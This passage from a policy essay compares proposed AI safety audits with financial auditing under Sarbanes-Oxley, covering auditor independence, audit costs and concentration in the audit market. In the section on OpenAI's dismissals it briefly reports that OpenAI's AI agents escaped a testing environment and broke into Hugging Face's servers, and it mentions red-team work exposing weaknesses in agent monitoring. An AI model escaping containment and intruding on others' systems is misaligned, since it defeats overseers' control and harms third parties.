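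If a ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor began with the Illinois audits in 2028, no AI developer would have to change auditor until 2038. A five-year limit would require a change in 2033, but it would work only if another qualified auditor without ties to the developer existed by then.

### Moving between auditor and developer

An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason not to annoy it. Once hired, the auditor still knows how former colleagues plan their tests, and those colleagues may be too trusting. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses both problems by requiring a one-year gap between auditing a client and working for it, but only for a few top jobs.

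Studies of auditors' moves to their clients disagree. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accounting adjustments at companies whose officers or directors included a former partner of their audit firm. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem at companies that had hired finance executives from their auditors.

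Credit ratings allow a cleaner test because several agencies rate the same company at the same time. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, followed analysts who left to join companies they had rated, and found that before leaving, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did. A one-year cooling-off period makes such a job less attractive, but it does not deter an analyst who is willing to wait.

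People move in both directions between AI developers and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, is weak on this point. Its checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can pass. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

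This gap has already appeared in one assessment. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one person who worked on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR did better to disclose the talks than to stay silent, but accountants' professional rules would have required the person to leave the audit as soon as the talks began.

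Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The rule for people arriving from developers would exclude fairly few staff from each audit. Suppose an evaluator has 40 technical staff and hires ten people a year, two from each of five developers. If newcomers may not assess their former employer for a year, an audit of any one of those developers loses two of the 40. If most recruits came from one developer, audits of that developer would lose more.

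The rule for auditors who leave to join a client is harder to copy. A developer can pay far more than a non-profit, and researchers might avoid evaluation work altogether if it closed off the best-paid jobs in their field. A legislature could start by requiring evaluators to report job talks with a developer and step aside from its audit, and by having a second person review a departing evaluator's recent work.

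### Shares, donations and friendships

In finance, nobody on an audit team may own shares in the client, and the ban extends to spouses, dependants and partners in the same office. Firms have struggled to follow even this simple rule. In 2000 an outside investigator reported that 1,301 of PwC's 2,698 American partners had admitted at least one independence violation. Almost half of the violations staff reported involved direct investments.

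Many AI safety experts have worked for developers that paid them partly in shares. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. A partner at an accounting firm can sell listed shares in minutes, but someone who holds shares in a private company often cannot sell them unless the company arranges it. An evaluator who had to sell would then need the developer's permission.

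Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a more practical approach. Apollo, which tests models for deception, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. Suppose an auditor has ten specialists, three with shares in developer A and two others with shares in its rival B. Excluding only those with shares in the audited company leaves seven people to audit A and eight to audit B. But someone with shares in B might gain from a harsh report on A, and excluding shareholders in either company would leave five people for each audit.

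A rule that American heart specialists have for writing medical guidelines could ease this trade-off. Under the rule, which Bak-Coleman cites as an example of good practice, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, in an audit of A, the two people with shares in B could run tests while the five without shares reached the conclusions.

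Whole organisations can have the same conflict. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not expressly bar an assessor even if a competitor of the developer controlled it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

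Donations have no close equivalent in financial auditing, where firms earn their income from fees. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This policy appears to have tightened, since METR's founder, Barnes, was open to such donations in an undated post, as long as the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. According to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing and whose staff helped write AEF-1, takes money from some non-executive employees and former employees of developers. No single donor provides most of its income. An auditor with other donors or fees could adopt METR's rule without losing any experts.

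Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw. That may be too strong for ordinary friendships, because the SEC's specific bans concern relatives and leave other personal ties to a general test of impartiality. An auditor whose partner or housemate works at the developer has good reason to step aside, but banning friendships would disqualify almost everyone in a field this small.

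Critics also complain about evaluators' shared outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. This tie could bias an auditor either way, since someone who fears AI catastrophe may judge a developer harshly, while someone with friends at the developer may be lenient. Using auditors from different professional backgrounds would do more to counter this bias than another ban.

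### Free computing and the next model

Evaluators need to run models many thousands of times, and developers often let them do so for free. METR accepts "significant free tokens" (developers charge for model use by the token) and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Five developers have offered AVERI credits. Apollo instead generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its work, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

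Giving an auditor the tokens needed for an audit is no more suspicious than lending an accountant a desk and the company's ledgers. Tokens for the auditor's other research are closer to a gift, which the developer can withdraw. A law could require developers to supply whatever computing the audit needs and require auditors to pay the market price for any they use in other work. This would not disqualify any auditor, though small non-profits would need more money.

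Access to the next model is more valuable than tokens, because an evaluator without it may have little to publish. METR, which takes no fees, examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships still affected the process. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and METR was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

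The admission is strong evidence of pressure because METR had nothing to gain by making it, although METR stands by its conclusions and a careful auditor would also leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. More money would not remove the pressure, because METR cannot buy access that a developer refuses to give, even after raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Later arrangements went further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, under terms that let Anthropic require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold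 information that could speed up its competitors. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, so they at least know how much of the evidence they can't check.

Finance has no rule against auditors depending on their clients for access, because a company that denies its auditor access cannot get the clean opinion it needs. An AI law could require auditors to qualify their reports when a developer withholds important evidence, which would give developers the same incentive to provide access without requiring additional experts.

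### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI announced that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details.

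The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain further, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

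These accounts do not settle who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's policy forbade. A developer also has good reasons to control information that could help a thief or a competitor. But colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell what is safe to say to METR, so they may say less, even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

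OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

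Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, and requires audit committees to accept confidential complaints about accounting. An AI law could add a written list of what staff may tell the auditor and a right to speak to the auditor without a manager present. The law could also require a developer that dismisses someone who has dealt with the auditor to give its reasons to the auditor and the regulator. The developer could still punish staff for genuine leaks.

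### Gaps in the Illinois ban

Illinois does not define "financial interest", so its ban most clearly covers cases where an auditing organisation owns shares in its client or the client owns shares in the auditing organisation. It may not cover shares owned by the auditor's employees, who probably hold much of the equity in this field.

| Tie | Nearest rule in finance | Position under the Illinois ban |
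|---|---|---|
| Auditor owns shares in the developer, or the reverse | Ban | Covered |
| Auditor's staff own shares in the developer | Ban for the audit team and some others | Unclear |
| Auditor sells the developer safety advice | Ban on many services | Unclear |
| A competing developer owns part of the auditor | No direct equivalent | Not covered |
| Auditor's staff recently worked for the developer, or want to | Cooling-off and removal from the audit | Not covered |
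| Developer's employees donate to the auditor | No direct equivalent | Probably not covered |
| Developer gives the auditor free computing | Limits on business relationships | Unclear |
| Auditor wants access to the next model | No direct equivalent | Not covered |
| Same lead auditor or firm for many years | Partner rotation; firm rotation in the EU | Not covered |

Disclosure in the audit report should reveal some of these ties. But the act does not list what counts as a conflict of interest, and an auditor that followed AEF-1's employment question could omit a job held at the developer last month. The legislature could fix much of this by defining "financial interest" to include staff shareholdings, paid advice and free computing beyond what the audit needs. It could also require auditors to disclose any jobs at the developer in the previous four years and any current job talks with it,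 without barring any expert from the work.

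## Estimating what a mandatory audit costs

Strict rules on auditors' other ties leave fewer eligible auditors, which probably makes each audit more expensive. A legislature needs a rough idea of the price before deciding how strict to be. The best guide in finance is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because it makes companies pay for an examination of their internal controls, as the Illinois act will.

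The auditor's fee is only one part of the cost. The company's own staff have to document procedures, gather evidence and answer the auditor's questions, and the company may buy software to help them. An audit can also delay a product. Companies may have to fund a regulator too, as American public companies do through the levy that pays for the PCAOB. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, analyzed an earlier survey of these costs in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Its analysis suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies spent on Section 404.

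### Forecasts and early bills

When the SEC adopted its Section 404 rules in 2003, it forecast that the managers' assessment of controls would cost each company about $91,000 a year, excluding the fee for the auditor's attestation. In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including the auditor's fee.

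The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SEC because the companies in the survey were large. Their revenue averaged about $5 billion, so $4.36 million was less than 0.1% of it. But the SEC's forecast left out the auditor's fee, so it was little help to companies that had to hire an auditor.

Section 404 was only one cause of the rise in audit fees in those years, according to Mark Cheffers, whose firm Audit Analytics supplied fee data to the business magazine CFO. Using that data, the magazine reported that fees rose by 42% at companies that did not yet have to comply.

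In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard for auditing controls with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. Christopher Cox, then SEC chairman, told Congress that the new standard and new guidance for managers would lower costs for small companies, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 costs will go down but no more delays*. He was probably right, since GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of attestation had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes.

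The PCAOB has not changed the standard since 2007, but some executives say its inspectors now expect more work. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. If those hours account for the whole fee, the hourly rate rose only from about $300 to $375, and most of the fee increase came from extra work. PCAOB officials replied that their inspection approach had stayed consistent. One company's experience cannot settle the dispute, but the cost of an audit depends on how much evidence inspectors expect as well as on what the standard requires.

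### Measuring the cost against similar companies

Comparing fees before and after a law mixes the law's effects with those of everything else that changed. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, avoided this problem by using the law's timetable. American companies could delay complying if their public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was under $75 million. Companies just above that line had to comply at once but were otherwise much like those just below it, so a sudden difference between the two groups is likely to come from the law. Foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay only the auditor's attestation, which gave Iliev a second comparison.

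Iliev found that Section 404 led companies to report earnings more conservatively, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, describes a working paper that compared companies around the same $75 million threshold and found that audit fees had effectively doubled.

GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption from attestation between 2019 and 2023. In the year they lost it, the median company's audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%. In a GAO statistical model that controlled for revenue, fees were 19% higher at companies that needed attestation. The sample was too small to represent all public companies. Auditors also do not bill separately for attestation, so some of the increase may have paid for other work.

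The first year was a poor guide to the full cost. The median audit fee had risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors for a trial run, and it rose by another $47,000 the year after. A company's internal costs tend to fall after the first year, because it writes most of its procedures and buys most of its software only once. A biotechnology company told GAO that attestation would double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 of internal costs, some of which would not recur. A first-year survey can therefore overstate a company's long-run internal costs and omit what it paid its auditor in advance.

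Attestation seems to have become cheaper over time. GAO cites a study of companies that first needed it between 2004 and 2007. Their fees rose by more than 50% in the year they first needed it, compared with about 8% at companies already covered. In GAO's own sample, the rise was only 13%. The two groups of companies differ, but the 2007 standard and years of practice probably explain part of the gap. The first AI audits are likely to be expensive too, because the standards will be new and auditors will have had little practice, so a legislature should not treat their price as permanent.

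### Small companies and the exemptions

Much of an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. An auditor has to understand the payroll system whether it pays 50 people or 50,000. Small companies also tend to have less developed controls, which require more testing. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports earlier GAO figures on audit fees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The median was $1.14 for every $100 of revenue at companies worth up to $75 million, and 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. At those rates, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay $570,000, while one with $5 billion would pay $6.5 million. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* notes that audits were a greater burden for small companies even before the act, though the gap widened afterward.

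Small companies complained, and the exemptions grew:

- The SEC repeatedly postponed attestation for companies with a float under $75 million, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.
- In 2012 Congress exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. These are mostly newly listed companies, and their yearly revenue must now be below $1.235 billion.
- In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a float under $700 million and yearly revenue under $100 million, such as biotechnology firms with nothing yet to sell.

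Managers of all these companies must still assess their own controls.

An exemption that ends abruptly gives companies a reason to stay small. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some companies temporarily lowered their market value when it was measured. AI laws with a single threshold could create the same incentive. If an audit cost $10 million, a developer with $499 million in revenue would have little reason to sign a $2 million contract in December that took it over the Illinois limit. A lighter audit for companies just above the threshold would reduce this problem.

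In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, under which only companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least five years of public reporting would still need attestation. The Federal Register's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) puts the number of newly exempt companies at 1,596, about 60% of those that need attestation now. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million. That is about $250,000 per newly exempt company, close to GAO's figure of $219,000.

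Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the five-year rule would exempt GE Vernova, which has a float of $144 billion but split from General Electric and began filing its own reports less than five years ago. The rule would also exempt newly listed technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. A large AI developer that went public could therefore go five years without having to buy an audit of its financial controls, even while it was buying audits of its safety controls.

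The SEC's best argument for exempting smaller companies is that the companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the total float. Float is a good measure of how much investors could lose. No such measure exists for AI, and revenue is a poor substitute. An exemption for AI developers with low revenue could therefore leave out much more of the risk than an exemption for small public companies does.

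### What companies and investors got for the money

Auditors seem to uncover problems when they examine companies' controls. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that the number of serious weaknesses small companies disclosed rose substantially when auditors first examined their controls. But managers often had to make their own first formal assessment in the same year, so the auditors may not account for the whole increase.

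Better controls should mean fewer restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The evidence here is mixed. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, show the average share of companies that made material restatements for each year:

| Type of company | Attestation required? | Share with a material restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | No | 2.5% |
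| Mid-sized companies | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large companies | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Small exempt companies restated slightly less often than mid-sized companies with attestation. This may make their reporting look more reliable than it is, because many have little or no revenue and such companies restate less often. The high rate among emerging growth companies is not clear evidence for attestation either, since most of them are young and still building their accounting departments.

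Control weaknesses last longer at companies without attestation. According to the Federal Register, about a quarter of small exempt companies reported ineffective controls for four years in a row up to 2024, compared with about 4% of mid-sized companies that had to get attestation. Small companies have less money to fix problems, so attestation probably explains only part of the difference.

The 2020 exemption allowed a more direct test of attestation, because many of the newly exempt companies stopped buying it. A study that the SEC cites compared these companies with ones that still needed attestation, and found no significant difference in the weaknesses managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. However, auditors had tested the exempt companies' controls until recently, and controls may take several years to deteriorate.

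Attestation is also an unreliable warning of misstated accounts. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an unfavourable opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had approved the controls of the other 66%, and reversed that opinion only after the problem became public.

Supporters' other main expected benefit is cheaper capital, because investors who trust a company's accounts should accept a lower return. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies sold their first shares at a bigger discount, or that traders demanded a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Both findings suggest that investors were less sure what the shares were worth. But the 2012 law relaxed several disclosure rules at once, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of attestation.

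Even a worthwhile saving would be hard to detect. A company with $1 billion of capital would recover GAO's $219,000 if its investors accepted a return just 0.022 percentage points lower:

$219,000 ÷ $1 billion ≈ 0.022%

Many other factors change a company's cost of capital by more than the reduction that would pay for an audit, so a study could easily miss a benefit of that size.

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to buy attestation in 2024, so most managers evidently thought it would cost their company more than it brought in. In a survey from 2008 and 2009, however, people inside companies judged that its benefits outweighed its costs, especially once they had some experience of it. Neither group had much reason to count the benefits to anyone else, such as greater confidence in the stock market as a whole. Leaving out those benefits matters more in AI, where outsiders would suffer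 most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer's refusal to buy an audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit is not worth its price.

### A rough price for an AI audit

Few cost figures for outside AI assessments are public, partly because developers keep most of the contracts confidential. The figures below are budgets and proposed funding, not prices.

| Figure | What it covers | Why it is a weak guide |
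|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff | Covers all of the institute's work |
| About $71 million in commitments over six months | METR, the non-profit evaluator | Covers all of METR's work, not one assessment |
| $10 million to $50 million a year per company | Koivula and Tlaie's proposed assessment fund | Based on developers' capital spending, not the cost of an assessment |

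If the auditor's fee were a round $10 million, it would buy about 26,700 hours at the $375 an hour in GAO's example, or 15 people for a year. AI specialists may cost more than accountants. The UK institute's budget works out at no more than £660,000 for each member of its technical staff, or about $860,000 at $1.30 to the pound. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 12 people. A team of 12 to 15 could spend a year with a developer's records, staff and systems, and its assessment would be far more thorough than any most developers have had so far.

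The Illinois act does not specify how thorough the audit must be, so a developer might find one for $1 million. A demanding, year-round audit could cost $50 million. The table compares all three prices with the size of the developer. The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over three years, so the table divides the act's limits by three.

| Developer | Yearly amount | $1 million audit | $10 million audit | $50 million audit |
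|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the Illinois threshold | $500 million revenue | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Earning $17 billion a quarter | $68 billion revenue | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.07% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's lower limit, by revenue | $16.7 million revenue | 6% | 60% | 300% |
| The same developer, by AI spending | $333 million spending | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |

For the largest developers, even the $50 million audit would be a minor expense. For a developer at the Illinois threshold, the $10 million audit would be a significant burden but probably not ruinous.

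Comparing the audit's cost with revenue overstates the burden on the company in the third row. That company spends $333 million a year on AI and earns $16.7 million, so its investors already cover a gap of more than $300 million. The audit would raise its AI spending by 3%. It would probably also need a smaller audit than an established developer with a dozen models, though the audit would not shrink in proportion to revenue.

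These figures cover only the auditor's fees. If those fees made up half of the total cost, as they roughly did under Section 404, the total for the $10 million audit would be $20 million, or 4% of revenue at the Illinois threshold. The auditor's share could be quite different for AI. A developer that already keeps good records of its tests would spend less on its own staff, while one with poor records might spend more on staff than on the auditor. Regulators' fees would add little at first, since Illinois has not created a body to inspect AI auditors.

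Is $20 million a year too much? Consider a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The audit would be worth its price if it lowered the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 5,000:

$100 billion × 1/5,000 = $20 million

Nobody has shown that an audit would reduce the risk by that much, and the evidence from Section 404 is a reason not to assume large effects. But the reduction required is small, and an audit might achieve it just by leading a developer to fix one serious security flaw.

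If an audit costs $10 million, the Illinois penalties may also be too low to make every developer buy one. Three yearly audits would cost $30 million. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer that skipped all three would owe at most $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $7 million in total. A well-known developer would probably still buy the audits to protect its reputation, but one with less reputation at stake might pay the penalties instead. The legislature could prevent this by setting the penalty for a missed audit at several times the likely fee.

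### What could raise or lower the price

AI developers change their products much faster than most companies change their accounting systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. The paper compares kinds of audit by cost and by how quickly their findings go out of date. Model tests are expensive because they need scarce specialists, and a new model or a new way around a model's safeguards can make their results obsolete. Governance reviews are cheap and their findings last longest, while reviews of security and monitoring systems fall in between on both measures. These are judgements about internal auditors, without dollar figures, but outside auditors would face much the same differences.

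An auditor can therefore save a lot by repeating only the work that goes out of date. Imagine that the $10 million audit consists of $4 million of model tests, $3 million of work on security and monitoring, and $3 million on governance. Repeating everything for 3.3 new models a year would cost $33 million. Repeating only the model tests would cost much less:

(3.3 × $4 million) + $6 million = $19.2 million

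Secure access also adds to the cost. If the Illinois limits on notes and copies made the team 20% slower, they would add $2 million to the $10 million fee. Developers would also have to provide secure rooms and supervise access to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or using AI to summarise it so that no auditor has to see it directly. Either could save money, though auditors would have to check that the AI summaries were accurate and complete.

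Different state laws could make developers pay for the same work more than once. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing several 2025 state bills with the EU's code, explains how differing definitions and deadlines make companies reformat the same evidence repeatedly. It recommends that developers keep one file per model family, based on the report the EU's code already asks for, and run one audit a year, timed to meet the earliest deadline.

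Suppose three states each required a $10 million audit. Separate audits would cost a developer $30 million. If 80% of the work served all three states, the developer would pay $10 million for the first audit and $2 million for each of the others, or $14 million in total. States could make it easier to reuse work by accepting one another's audits, as long as they agreed on who was qualified to do them. Otherwise developers might seek their audits in the most lenient state. A single federal audit would avoid the duplication.

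Auditors could also reuse evidence from other inspections. Many developers already buy security certifications, and an auditor who trusted the certifier would not need to repeat every test. Agreed standards would save time because each auditor would no longer have to invent its own methods and defend them to the developer's lawyers. But audits could cost more if those standards required deeper testing than auditors do now.

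Automation is likely to save money later rather than at once. Software could record when staff first used each model and flag any model they used before it was tested. Finance executives told GAO that new technology of this kind raises audit costs in its first year, because the auditor has to test the technology too. AI audits would also cost more at first, especially if the developer wrote the software meant to detect the developer's own mistakes.

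### Whether delay is the bigger objection

Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that financial regulation has important indirect costs, which may not depend on a company's size. Exempting small companies would not reduce those costs for large ones. For an AI developer, the most obvious indirect cost is a delayed product release.

This estimate assumes that a new model raises its developer's revenue by 10% from the day it is released, and that an audit delays the release by two weeks.

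| Developer's yearly revenue | Extra revenue per day | Revenue lost in two weeks | Delay that costs as much as a $10 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | $18.6 million | About $260 million | About half a day |
| $500 million | $137,000 | About $1.9 million | 73 days |

These figures overstate the loss because they count revenue rather than profit, and some customers would buy two weeks later. But they also leave out customers who would switch to a competitor permanently. Even if the true loss were a tenth as large, a two-week delay would cost the bigger developer $26 million, more than twice the fee. The smaller developer has more reason to worry about the fee.

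Delay is therefore the stronger objection for the largest developers, but only to a rule that makes them wait for the auditor before they release a model. The Illinois act has no such rule. Its yearly audit would still take up the time of engineers and safety staff, but the company can reduce that burden by hiring more people.

The continuing assessments in the FRONTIER Act could delay a model's release, because an assessor could recommend corrections while the developer was preparing it or warn the government of an imminent catastrophe. The rule is meant to hold back a model after such a warning, but a mistaken warning could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so the government should be able to review one within days.

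A legislature that wants audits before release could limit the delay by making only the model tests a condition of release and leaving governance and security to a yearly review. Gomez and colleagues point out that many developers already include external model tests in their release process, so the added delay might be short. The law could also give the auditor a deadline. The clock should start only when the auditor has the model and the records it asked for, because otherwise a developer could shorten the audit by handing them over late.

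## Planning for a market with few auditors

A developer can expect a fair price and a real choice only if several qualified auditors want its business. Large public companies have bought audits for almost a century and still have only four firms to choose from, often fewer in practice. AI developers will probably start with fewer auditors than that, and only a handful of developers will be buying audits.

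### How eight large firms became four

In the 1980s eight accounting firms audited nearly all large American companies. Two mergers in 1989 created the firms now called EY and Deloitte and cut the number to six. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998 to form PwC, and Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four. KPMG and EY also announced a merger in 1997, and there would probably be three firms now if they hadn't dropped it a few months later.

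By 2002 the Big Four audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of public-company sales, according to GAO figures in Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*. Smaller firms audited the rest, almost all of them small companies. GAO found in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that the Big Four still audited 98% of companies with revenue above $1 billion, but that their share of companies with revenue under $100 million had fallen from 44% to 22% in four years. Their share of large-company audits has barely changed since, and they audit almost every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

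Scale is the main reason so few firms audit large companies. The audit of a multinational can take hundreds of people in dozens of countries, including specialists in subjects such as derivatives and tax. A smaller firm would have to hire these people before it won the client that would pay for them. Reputation makes winning that client harder, since 88% of the public companies that GAO surveyed for its 2003 study would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. A smaller firm would also risk bankruptcy, because investors' losses at one large client could exceed the firm's assets and all the insurance it can buy.

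Independence rules narrow the choice further. A bank might use one of the Big Four as its auditor, another for part of its internal audit and a third to build a financial computer system. If the bank wanted a new auditor, only the fourth firm could start at once. The other two would first have to give up work that may pay better than the audit. In GAO's survey for the 2008 study, 82% of large companies said they had three or fewer firms to choose from.

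### Prices, quality and the KPMG settlement

Economists would expect four audit firms to charge more than eight would, but this has been hard to prove. In 2003, GAO found that a few firms dominated large-company audits but found no evidence that this had weakened price competition. Fees had risen sharply by the time of its 2008 study, but GAO could not separate the effect of concentration from that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had given auditors much more to do. About 60% of large companies thought the market for their audits had too little competition. GAO considered remedies such as limiting auditors' liability and concluded that none was needed immediately.

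Research on how market concentration affects audit quality is mixed. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared 42 countries. Companies reported better-quality earnings where the Big Four had a larger combined share of the market, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, compared American cities and found that auditors in more concentrated markets seemed more willing to let clients adjust their profits to meet targets. Large firms may do better work than small ones if they have to compete with one another.

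*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimated that the exit of any one of the Big Four would cost American companies more than $1 billion a year, even if the other three did not raise their fees, because some would lose an auditor that suited them.

Prosecutors faced that risk in 2005. KPMG's American firm admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, which created at least $11 billion in false losses and helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. The Justice Department charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. KPMG complied, and the department had dropped the charge by early 2007. Prosecutors had refused Andersen's request for a similar deal three years before KPMG's.

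Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. The number of firms was probably not the only consideration, since KPMG had admitted wrongdoing, and in its tax business rather than its audits. But everyone involved knew that an indictment could have left large companies with three auditors.

### Britain's attempt to create more competitors

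Britain has tried harder than the United States to reduce the Big Four's dominance of auditing. The construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018 after KPMG approved its accounts, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then studied the audit market. It reported in 2019 that the Big Four did 97% of audits for the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

The CMA recommended that most of these companies have two auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. The two would sign the opinion together and share liability for it. Ministers preferred a weaker version, the managed shared audit, in which a smaller firm would audit some of the company's subsidiaries and gain experience while the main auditor remained responsible for the whole audit. The government committed to this plan in 2022, but Parliament has not passed the law needed to carry it out.

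The CMA also wanted the Big Four to separate their audit and consulting businesses. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, agreed a version with the firms without waiting for a law. Each firm had until June 2024 to give its audit practice its own board and accounts, and to base audit partners' pay on the practice's profits. Separation makes it harder for a firm to use audits to win consulting work, but it doesn't increase the number of auditors, and each firm still has one set of owners. EY tried to go further by splitting into two companies worldwide, but abandoned the plan in 2023 after its American leaders objected.

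Smaller firms have won some clients anyway, partly because the Big Four dropped companies they considered too risky. By 2022 smaller firms audited roughly one in ten FTSE 350 companies, although the Big Four still collected nearly all the fees. The quality of the smaller firms' work did not keep up with this growth. In FRC inspection results published in 2024, fewer than half of the audits checked at BDO and Forvis Mazars, the two main challengers, were good or needed only limited improvement, compared with about three-quarters at the six largest firms combined. The FRC checks few audits at each firm and tends to choose risky ones, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap was wide.

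### Six developers and three auditors

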